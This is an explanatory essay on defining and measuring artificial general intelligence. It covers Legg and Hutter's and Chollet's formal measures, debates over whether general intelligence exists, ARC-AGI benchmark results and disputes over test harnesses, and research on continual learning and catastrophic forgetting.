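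Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding *K* requires showing that no shorter program gives the same result, and the obvious way is to run all the shorter ones. Some of them never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A researcher can therefore keep finding shorter descriptions without knowing, in general, whether the latest is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true value but never finish. A practical test can also include only a finite sample of the environments.

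Legg and Hutter defend a definition that nobody can fully apply. They compare it with the definition of randomness, since no one can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern. But if mathematicians defined "random" as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all and still had an obvious pattern. Any definition of AGI that consists of a list of benchmarks has the same weakness.

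A more serious problem for judging AGI is that nobody knows what a person would score, and a scale without a human score can't show when a machine has reached human breadth. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might do no better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The frameworks that Legg later helped write at Google DeepMind do measure machines against people, and Burnell and colleagues call human capabilities "a key reference point".

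### Chollet's measure

Chollet thinks that a human reference point is unavoidable. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm can therefore be better only for some range of problems, and Chollet argues that the range that matters to people is the only one they can currently assess. (The theorem does not refute Legg and Hutter, because it gives every problem equal weight and they do not.)

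Chollet also wants to take into account what a system needed to become skilled. A program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and respond to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, although it hardly generalises at all. He says that developers can "buy" skill with training data or by writing their own knowledge into the program.

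His formula divides by both:

intelligence = the average over tasks of *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *G* / (*P* + *E*)

Whoever does the measuring chooses the tasks. *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and *ω* is how much the measurer values reaching it. *C* is a curriculum, one particular course of training that brings the system to that level, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only successful curricula, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the score. (Another version of the formula uses the highest skill the system can reach instead of a fixed level.)

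The remaining terms are *P* for priors (what the system knows at the start), *E* for experience and *G* for the difficulty of the generalisation. Chollet measures all of them against *S*, the shortest program that would solve the task. *H*(*S*) is the length of that program, the same kind of quantity as Legg and Hutter's *K*. *H*(*S* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that could produce *S* if it had *x* to work from. Then:

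*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | initial system)] / *H*(*S*)

*P* is 0 if the initial system contains nothing useful for the task and 1 if it already contains the whole solution. Knowledge irrelevant to the task barely affects *P*.

*E* = Σ [*H*(*S* | current system) − *H*(*S* | current system, new data)] / *H*(*S*), summed over the steps of training

Each step adds to the system's experience only the useful information in the new data that it did not already have. Noise adds nothing. Repetition adds experience each time for a slow learner that still needs it, but adds nothing once the system has absorbed the point.

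*G* = *H*(*S* | best training program, initial system) / *H*(*S*)

The "best training program" is the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training examples. If it also solves the real task, *G* is 0. Chollet gives the example of a program that has to label points on a line. In training it learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule that fits is something like "true if above zero". That rule mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labeled it correctly.

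Chollet warns against keeping only the simplest behaviour that would have worked so far. He remarks that a child who had learned only how to get as many sweets as possible by the age of ten would not be well educated. His warning is consistent with Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, because they apply it to descriptions of the environment rather than to behaviour.

### Equal skill after 10 hours and 10,000

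Suppose two systems reach the same skill at one task, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. For simplicity, let *ω* × *θ* be 1, let both systems always reach the required skill, and let both have *G* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.2. Suppose also that each hour of practice provides information worth 5% of the solution. The fast learner absorbs all of it, so its experience is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The slow learner absorbs only a thousandth of it each hour, so nearly all the same information is still left to learn in the next hour, and its experience is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500.

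fast learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.71

slow learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 500) ≈ 0.001

By Chollet's measure the fast learner is about 700 times as intelligent, while a test of skill would give both the same mark.

The formula does not include the hours of practice. If the second system had learned everything in its first 10 hours and nothing from the other 9,990 hours of drills, its experience would also be 0.5, and the two scores would be equal. A third system might reach the same skill after a single hour because its developers built in 90% of the solution. *P* is then 0.9, and *G* is at most 0.1 because only a tenth of the solution is left to find. Its score is therefore at most 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, well below that of the system that practised for 10 hours.

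A fair comparison between a machine and a person therefore requires the same tasks, the same required skill level and similar prior knowledge. The last condition is hard to meet with a language model. In Chollet's terms, the training procedure is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only its product, a "skill program" that is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on. If the finished model is instead treated as the learner, because it can learn from examples in its prompt, then everything relevant it absorbed in training counts as prior knowledge, and it would get little credit for writing a good sonnet after seeing one example.

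Like *K*, *H* cannot be computed, so nobody can calculate these scores for a real system either. Chollet offers the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests, including his own, ARC, and does not claim that it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

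The formula also leaves out computing time, energy and risk, which Chollet suggests adding where they matter. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) includes limits on energy, time and memory in its definition. It also gives credit for useful structure whether it came from learning or evolution, while Chollet would count any structure the system started with as a prior and divide by it.

### Judging by what a system can do

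OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system can meet this definition whether it needed 10 hours of practice or 10,000, and even if engineers wrote in all its knowledge by hand.

Morris and colleagues see that as a strength and suggest that economic value could serve as a measure. But they note that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. The phrase "most economically valuable work" is also vague. A system might be able to do more than half of all jobs by number but less than half by wages, and the charter does not specify which measure to use. OpenAI may now care less about the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that new principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman, put more emphasis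 on present problems and less on a future AGI.

Morris and colleagues' own framework, "Levels of AGI", rates systems by how well and how broadly they perform. Its first principle is to judge capabilities, not processes. Morris and colleagues argue that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world. They consider it impractical to require consciousness, because scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. They also see no need for a machine to resemble the brain, since language models have succeeded without learning as people do. They allow that research into how models work internally may eventually make it possible to measure processes too.

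None of these reasons counts against requiring the ability to learn. The "processes" that Morris and colleagues set aside, such as understanding, consciousness and resemblance to a brain, are hard to observe from outside. But a tester can observe learning by giving a system an unfamiliar task and watching whether it improves. Morris and colleagues themselves call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality.

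Morris and colleagues therefore disagree with Chollet less than the slogan suggests. Both would want an AGI to be able to learn, but Chollet would also count how much information it used to do so, whereas Morris and colleagues care about the level of performance it reaches. Their framework doesn't specify how much learning is enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the framework gives requirements for future benchmarks but no tests that someone could run now.

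### When the way a system got its skill matters

Chollet uses OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, to show what a test of skill can miss. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

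Someone who judges by performance could rightly reply that OpenAI Five didn't perform well enough and that a broader test would have shown this. But no test can include a situation that nobody has thought of yet, and a system with frozen skills can handle such a situation only if it happens to resemble something in its training. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long-standing critic of language models, considers this the central issue. The Decoder reports him citing a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

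On the other hand, slow learning may not matter much if it ends in broad competence, because developers can train a system once and then copy it. If 10,000 hours of practice produce a thousand useful copies, that is 10 hours per copy, the same as if a thousand fast learners had each practised for 10 hours. A hospital choosing a system to read X-rays would care how often it is right, and has no obvious reason to care how many X-rays it needed in training.

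The strength of this defence depends on how often the work changes. Suppose a task changes completely every month (about 730 hours), and a system has to learn it from scratch each time. A system that relearns in 10 hours would be competent about 99% of the time, while one that needs 10,000 hours would never become competent. If the task changed only every twenty years, the slower system would be competent about 94% of the time. Developers can shorten the delay by running practice faster than real time, as OpenAI did with Dota 2, but only where they have a good simulator. Judging by performance is therefore reasonable for stable work, but when the work keeps changing, a judge also needs to know how fast the system learns.

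Each definition of intelligence leads to a different kind of machine, and progress towards one need not be progress towards another. Wang compares the definitions to the views in Su Shi's poem about Mount Lu, which looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. Both are views of the whole mountain, so nobody can assemble the mountain by joining them. Wang thinks it is a mistake to treat the definitions as partial descriptions of one thing, like the blind men's reports of the elephant.

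The choice also affects whether the idea of superintelligence makes sense. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, Wang says, machines may well surpass people, because machines keep solving more problems while the set people can solve stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a set of principles for adapting, a machine that follows them might be much more powerful than a person, but Wang would not call its intelligence a different or higher kind.

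### Whether general intelligence exists

LeCun, like the psychologist Alison Gopnik, rejects the concept of general intelligence. He called it "complete BS" on a podcast in late 2025, according to The Decoder, because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence isn't general. "Humans are highly specialized," he said in a talk reported by Columbia Engineering. He thinks people seem general to themselves because they can only think of problems that a human mind can grasp.

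There is good evidence that people are specialised. Chollet notes that they struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers and can hardly solve four-dimensional spatial puzzles. Evolution prepared people to find their way efficiently, and they are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. It never prepared them to travel as far as possible, and when researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

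Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and, in The Decoder's words, accused him of a fundamental category error. The charge makes sense if "general" does not mean "universal". The facts about multiplication and long routes show that people are not good at every possible problem, but AGI requires only the breadth that people have.

Chollet, who agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised, compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies cannot survive on Venus or in most of the universe, yet they can run, swim, climb mountains and play basketball, far more than evolution shaped them to do. It would be odd to conclude from these limits that general fitness does not exist.

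LeCun has a strong argument against AGI as an absolute standard, but not against comparing machines with people. He makes that comparison himself when he says he thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence, a goal he would rather call "advanced machine intelligence". Although he and Hassabis disagreed about the word, they judged the systems of the time similarly. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both men said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. A few months later, according to The Decoder, Hassabis saw humanity in the foothills of the singularity, while LeCun still did not consider language models intelligent.

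Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to using AGI as a goal for the field. They identify six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an "illusion of consensus", which could easily arise from the definitions above. A researcher following Chollet and an executive following OpenAI's charter could both say they were working towards AGI, although the researcher wanted efficient learning and the executive wanted systems that outperform people at paid work. Another is presuming that the goal is neutral about values. The charter counts only work with economic value, and even Chollet's formula contains *ω*, which somebody has to set.

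Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop organising their work around general intelligence. They want researchers to set more specific goals, accept that several different goals are worthwhile, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing them. Chollet also objects to vague goals, which he thinks led the field to chase victories at games, but his remedy is a better definition of general intelligence, which he offers as a "North Star" for research.

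Someone checking a company's claim to have built AGI can't avoid the term, unlike a researcher setting a goal. But "Our system is an AGI" is too vague to test until the company says which tasks it means, which people it is comparing the system with, and whether the system must be able to learn tasks its developers didn't prepare it for.

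## Testing how efficiently a system learns something new

To find out whether a system can learn tasks its developers didn't prepare it for, a tester has to make sure it can't succeed with what it already knows. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt at this. He released the first version, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019 with the paper that contains his formula for intelligence. The formula divides by prior knowledge and experience. A test designer can try to make both roughly equal for all test takers, so that differences in score mostly reflect how well each one learns.

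According to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) in *ARC Prize 2025*, every task in the tests follows its own rule and comes with only a few examples, so practice on other tasks should be of little use. The tasks that count towards official scores are secret. The tests require no language or facts about the world, only "core knowledge" that children typically have by the age of four, such as simple counting, the difference between inside and outside, and the idea that an object stays in one piece when it moves. People also take the tests, which provides the human score that Legg and Hutter's measure lacks.

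### Grid puzzles

The first two versions consist of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Suppose three example grids each show several green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. Beside each grid is a solved version, where the inside of every closed outline is yellow and nothing else has changed. The test taker then sees a fourth grid, with outlines of new shapes and sizes, and has two attempts to produce its solved version with every cell correct. Nobody states the rule, but most people would see it quickly.

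ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but usually requires several steps of reasoning. For example, the colour inside each outline might depend on the outline's size, with a key in one corner showing the colour for each size. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical paper on the third version, reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second. Two people who tried the first version's hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For the second version, the foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, tested more than 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved.

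Language models did very badly at first. On the first version, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second. Both tests are now saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them.

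These scores are weaker evidence of learning than they seem. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. The hidden test puzzles may then hardly be new to the model, even though they are still secret. The foundation suspects something like this has happened. In one test, it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, puzzles in which digits stood for colours, without mentioning colours in the prompt. The model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)", which is the right colour for 3 in ARC-AGI's public files. ARC Prize (2025) could not tell whether companies had trained on such data deliberately, or how much it had helped.

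### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. After each action the game shows the new grid and waits, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. In *tu93*, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, a newcomer must work out which cells represent the player, what each key does, how the guards and patrols behave, and how the level ends.

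The example pairs in a grid puzzle contain all the information a solver needs, but a player of these games has to look for it. The foundation therefore says the games test exploration and goal-setting as well as reasoning. Each game has at least six levels. The first works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". To check that games were novel, they compared program lengths, much as Chollet's formula does. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The designers also tested levels with automated players that pressed keys at random, and rejected any level, apart from tutorials, that these players could beat more than once in 10,000 tries.

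Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing companies' models, and 55 are for a competition in which entries run offline. The foundation calls the second group "semi-private" because testing a model over the internet means sending the games to the company that runs it, which has to agree not to keep the data.

### Scoring a level

Finishing a level earns a score that depends on how many actions it took:

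level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here *a* is the number of actions the model took, and *h* is the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves.

Suppose the human figure is 20 actions. A model that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, while one that takes 40 scores 25%. Without the square, the second model would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous for taking twice as many actions. A model that finishes in 10 actions would score 400% without the maximum, and one lucky shortcut could outweigh failures elsewhere.

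Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2 and so on. If a model matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, its score for the game is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 0.47

The total score is the average over all the games. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. By then the model could earn at most 4% for that level, but stopping it also prevents it from attempting the later levels.

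The formula uses the number of actions as a measure of experience. A system that tries everything will take far more actions than one that works out the rules from a few observations, so the score measures learning efficiency much more directly than the share of puzzles solved does. However, the score does not account for computing time or money.

### How people did

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public and tested them at a centre in San Francisco. Each spent 90 minutes on a series of games and received at least $115, plus $5 for every game completed. They saw each game only once and had no training. The testers discarded sessions in which people rushed through many games with little effort. A game stayed in the test only if at least two of about ten people solved it from start to finish. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the result as "Humans score 100%".

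That does not mean a typical person would score 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or about 42%. All ten people who tried *r11l* finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried *bp35* did. OpenAI later estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

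The human figure for each level also leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. A model that scores 100% has therefore matched the median successful player on every level of every game, which hardly any individual tester could have done. For the same reason, a model that scores 50% may already be about as good as an average person at these games, even though it looks only halfway to human level.

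### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the test came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1% that spring. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

GPT-6 Astra followed in early September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it two scores on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI featured the higher score in the launch at which it welcomed people to the "AGI era". The two scores came from different harnesses, the software around a model that sets what it sees, remembers and can do in a test.

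### What the two harnesses do

A model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless software stores it or sends it again, and in ARC-AGI-3 every move needs a new request. In the Standard harness, the software sends the model the current grid and a record of earlier moves. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that contains its chosen action and any notes it wants to keep. The software carries out the action and adds the reply to the record, but not the private reasoning. At the next move, the model has to work out what it was trying to do from the record, including its notes.

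OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that in July the benchmark's official harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 grids, and some games last for hundreds of moves. Late in such a game, the model could no longer see the early levels, where the designers had intended it to learn the basics.

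The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer supplies. The harness sends the new grid with a reference to the previous response, and the developer's system restores the private reasoning from earlier moves. When the conversation becomes too long, the system replaces the older part with a summary (called compaction), and the game continues.

Suppose a model works out on move 12 that pressing a certain key rotates every blue piece, but replies only with its next action. It can use that discovery on move 13 in the Provider Adapter harness, but has to make it again in the Standard harness. If it makes a mistake or runs another experiment, it uses up actions, and the scoring formula squares the loss. When OpenAI tried retained reasoning and compaction with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as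 much text.

In Astra's results, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it did far better with the adapter than at maximum effort without it.

In the Standard results, Astra unexpectedly scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

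The gap between harnesses was still there in the autumn. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the Standard scores of several later models, and ARC Prize's results page lists the higher ones:

| Model | Released | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
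| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness even changes which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points without it.

### Which harness is fairer

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. It also notes that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although they came from different harnesses. The proper comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement in two months.

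ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the Standard harness. It treats every company's model the same way and gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage under these conditions by taking good notes. The rise to 81.2% in November suggests that models can learn to do so.

On the other hand, the people in the San Francisco study had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person whose thoughts vanished after every move, leaving only a few written remarks, would probably do badly too. OpenAI also says its models learned to work with retained reasoning during training and that ChatGPT uses the same settings. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings as fair if their developer did not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He sees "a potential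 parity issue" between companies but considers it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

The Provider Adapter is the better test of whether a system has human-like learning ability, because it comes closer to the conditions under which people played. The question is what the whole system can do, including its memory. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies or tracking progress over time.

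This argument does not extend to harnesses that people build specifically for the test. Researchers at Duke University built one after working with three of the public games. On a version of another game, *tr87*, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on *bp35* the model scored 0% with or without it. Some of the skill in such a system comes from the people who designed it, and that skill may not carry over to the next game.

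*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further with a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. With two Claude models older than Astra, Schema scored 99% on the public games. But when the first model scored below 80 on a game, the researchers ran the second one and kept the better result, whereas the people in the study had only one attempt.

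### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize had expected that even AI systems able to finish the games would need much more exploration than people do. But Astra, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which the leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people.

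In its visible notes from the Standard runs, Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve the maze in *tu93*, added rules for combat, and then wrote another program to predict where the patrols would go. These are signs that it was building a model of the game and not just trying keys.

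Astra cost much more per game than people did. The run in which it beat the human figure on 96% of levels cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses. It also estimates that electricity equal to the energy a person's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Computing prices may fall quickly, and they are a poor measure of how much a system learns from each observation. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can "as efficiently as a human can", and whether Astra meets that standard depends on which resource one counts.

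### The December competition

On 4 December ARC Prize announced the results of its annual competition, in which entries must run without internet access on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles. Four teams passed 85%, whereas the previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, which was not enough for the $700,000 grand prize.

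*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a strong competition entry from a modest system. The agent uses an openly available language model, compressed to fit the competition's hardware. For ARC-AGI-3, it had one graphics processor and nine hours. It tests hypotheses about a game with short series of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful programs in files that it can still read after earlier parts of the conversation are gone. On the competition's public leaderboards, it scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

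The agent scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 than the first Astra did in the Standard harness, but the two scores are not comparable. The competition uses different hidden games, and Frieder designed the agent for this test, while Astra's official runs were meant to measure how a general-purpose model performs on it. ARC Prize keeps specially prepared systems off its main leaderboard for that reason.

Much smaller programs have also made progress on the grid puzzles. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It has some built-in knowledge of shapes and patterns, and it searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples. It solved 13.33% of the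 public evaluation puzzles, taking about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor.

These results make a high score on ARC-AGI-2 weaker evidence of general intelligence, just as Deep Blue did for skill at chess. A system that can hold a conversation may use broad abilities to solve the puzzles, but the small programs show that a specialised method can also solve a fair number of them. This is less clear for ARC-AGI-3, because the best offline agents still contain a general language model.

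### Whether a perfect score proves AGI

ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is an AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who presses a key and sees a door open can rely on that result, but a shopkeeper who raises a price and sees sales fall can't be sure why, because the weather or a competitor may have been the cause. The shopkeeper also has to choose a goal, and no final screen will confirm that it was the right one. The official scores also don't measure whether a model keeps what it has learned for later tasks, which *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests separately.

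The obvious reply is that ARC Prize built the test to isolate the ability it said models lacked. When it published the human results, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The technical paper said that AI reasoning depended on knowledge of the subject in a way that human reasoning did not, and the games were supposed to require no such knowledge. If scores below 1% were good evidence that models could not learn unfamiliar things efficiently, a score of 99.9% should be good evidence that a model now can.

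That reply works against anyone who still says that language models cannot learn a new task from a little experience. It doesn't show that Astra is an AGI, because the ability may be necessary without being sufficient. Failing a test of a necessary ability can rule a system out, but passing removes only that objection. ARC Prize's position is therefore consistent, and it warned from the start that a saturated benchmark would not prove AGI. But it can no longer cite the gap on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence for its position.

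A more serious doubt is whether the games were new to Astra. Training on millions of invented games could have prepared it for the format, as may have happened with the grid puzzles. The designers tried to prevent this by making the hidden games differ from the public ones, and there is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way. But keeping the hidden games secret only stops developers from training on those particular games, not on similar ones. If Astra had become much better at learning in general, we would also expect it to improve on other tests, and the evidence for that is mixed. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, although it did better on long knowledge-work projects. Many of those tests reward knowledge or reliability, so a better learner would not necessarily score higher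 on them.

Chollet's own standard is more demanding than any single test. He wrote in 2024 that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Astra's result closes one such gap between people and AI, and researchers are still looking for others. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will require test takers to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. To apply Chollet's standard, researchers will need to check both whether models fail the new tasks and whether ordinary people find them easy. If most people fail too, the test may reveal a limit of current AI, but not one that separates it from human-level general intelligence.

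## Testing whether what is learned lasts

Continual learning means acquiring knowledge and skills during use and keeping them without losing earlier ones. Someone who starts a new job has to do this for years, whereas a player who works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to remember them only until the game ends. Many researchers think continual learning is the main ability that current AI lacks, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release.

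The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for this view in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy his transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things about what his audience liked and what interested him. A model could also improve within a session, and its suggestions became useful after he had rewritten about four of its bad paragraphs, but by the next session it had lost everything it had learned about his style. Patel concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of their raw intelligence.

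*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the problem to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can no longer form new long-term memories. Similarly, nothing in a model's context, the text it is currently processing, moves into its parameters. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought ordinary engineering could close most gaps between GPT-5 and a well-educated adult, but they expected continual learning to require a breakthrough, perhaps one as big as the first reasoning models.

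### How training overwrites old skills

The natural solution would be to keep training the model while it works, but new training can destroy old skills. Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1. On an old task, it outputs *a* + *b* and the right answer is 2, so it is correct. On a new task, it outputs *a* and the right answer is 3. Training on the new task raises *a* to 3, so the model now outputs 4 instead of 2 on the old task.

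The model could have done both tasks, since *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would get both right. But the training data contained only the new task, so the loss did not include errors on the old one. The same thing happens on a much larger scale in a language model, where each of billions of parameters may contribute to many skills. According to the short history in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers showed in 1989 that neural networks trained on one task after another could lose what they had learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

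One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. With both tasks in the data, training would find *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. But the developer has to keep the old data, which may be private or enormous, and pay to train on it again.

Another remedy protects the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, by adding a penalty for changing them:

total loss = loss on the new task + *λ* × Σ *F* × (new value − old value)²

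*F* is an estimate of how important each parameter was for the old tasks, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, let the loss on the new task be (*a* − 3)² and *λF* be 1. The total is lowest at *a* = 2, where the model is wrong by 1 on both tasks. With a stronger penalty, the model would keep more of the old skill but learn less of the new one.

Developers can also freeze the old parameters and add new ones. If the new task uses *a* + *c*, training can set *c* to 2 and leave the old task alone. The system then has to recognise which task it is facing, and it grows with every task. A popular method called LoRA trains a small set of extra parameters on top of a frozen model, but if a developer reuses those parameters for one task after another, training on a new task can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. *LiT* (2026) compares LoRA with a new method, also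 called LiT, on a series of eight tasks, using Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. LoRA at first did better than LiT on MeetingBank, a test of summarising meetings, but by the end of the series its score had fallen to 16.3, while LiT's was 57.9. How much a model forgets therefore depends partly on the training method, though eight tasks are far fewer than an employee learns in a year.

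Some researchers want to train models during use. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) proposes that a personal agent should record its work during the day and update its parameters while the user is away. The records need processing first, because an agent that simply learned to imitate its own work would also learn its mistakes. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units.

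Even if models could learn without forgetting, millions of people would still share the same copy of a model's parameters. A company that wanted the model to learn one customer's preferences would have to store separate parameters for that customer or change the model for everyone. After each update, it would also have to check that the model had not become less capable or less safe in other ways.

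### What notes keep and what they lose

Most agents learn by changing what surrounds the model. *Continual Learning Exam* describes both kinds of learning with one formula:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *s* for everything its harness stores outside them, *e* for the latest experience and *U* for the procedure for learning from it. In a typical agent today, *θ* stays the same and only *s* changes.

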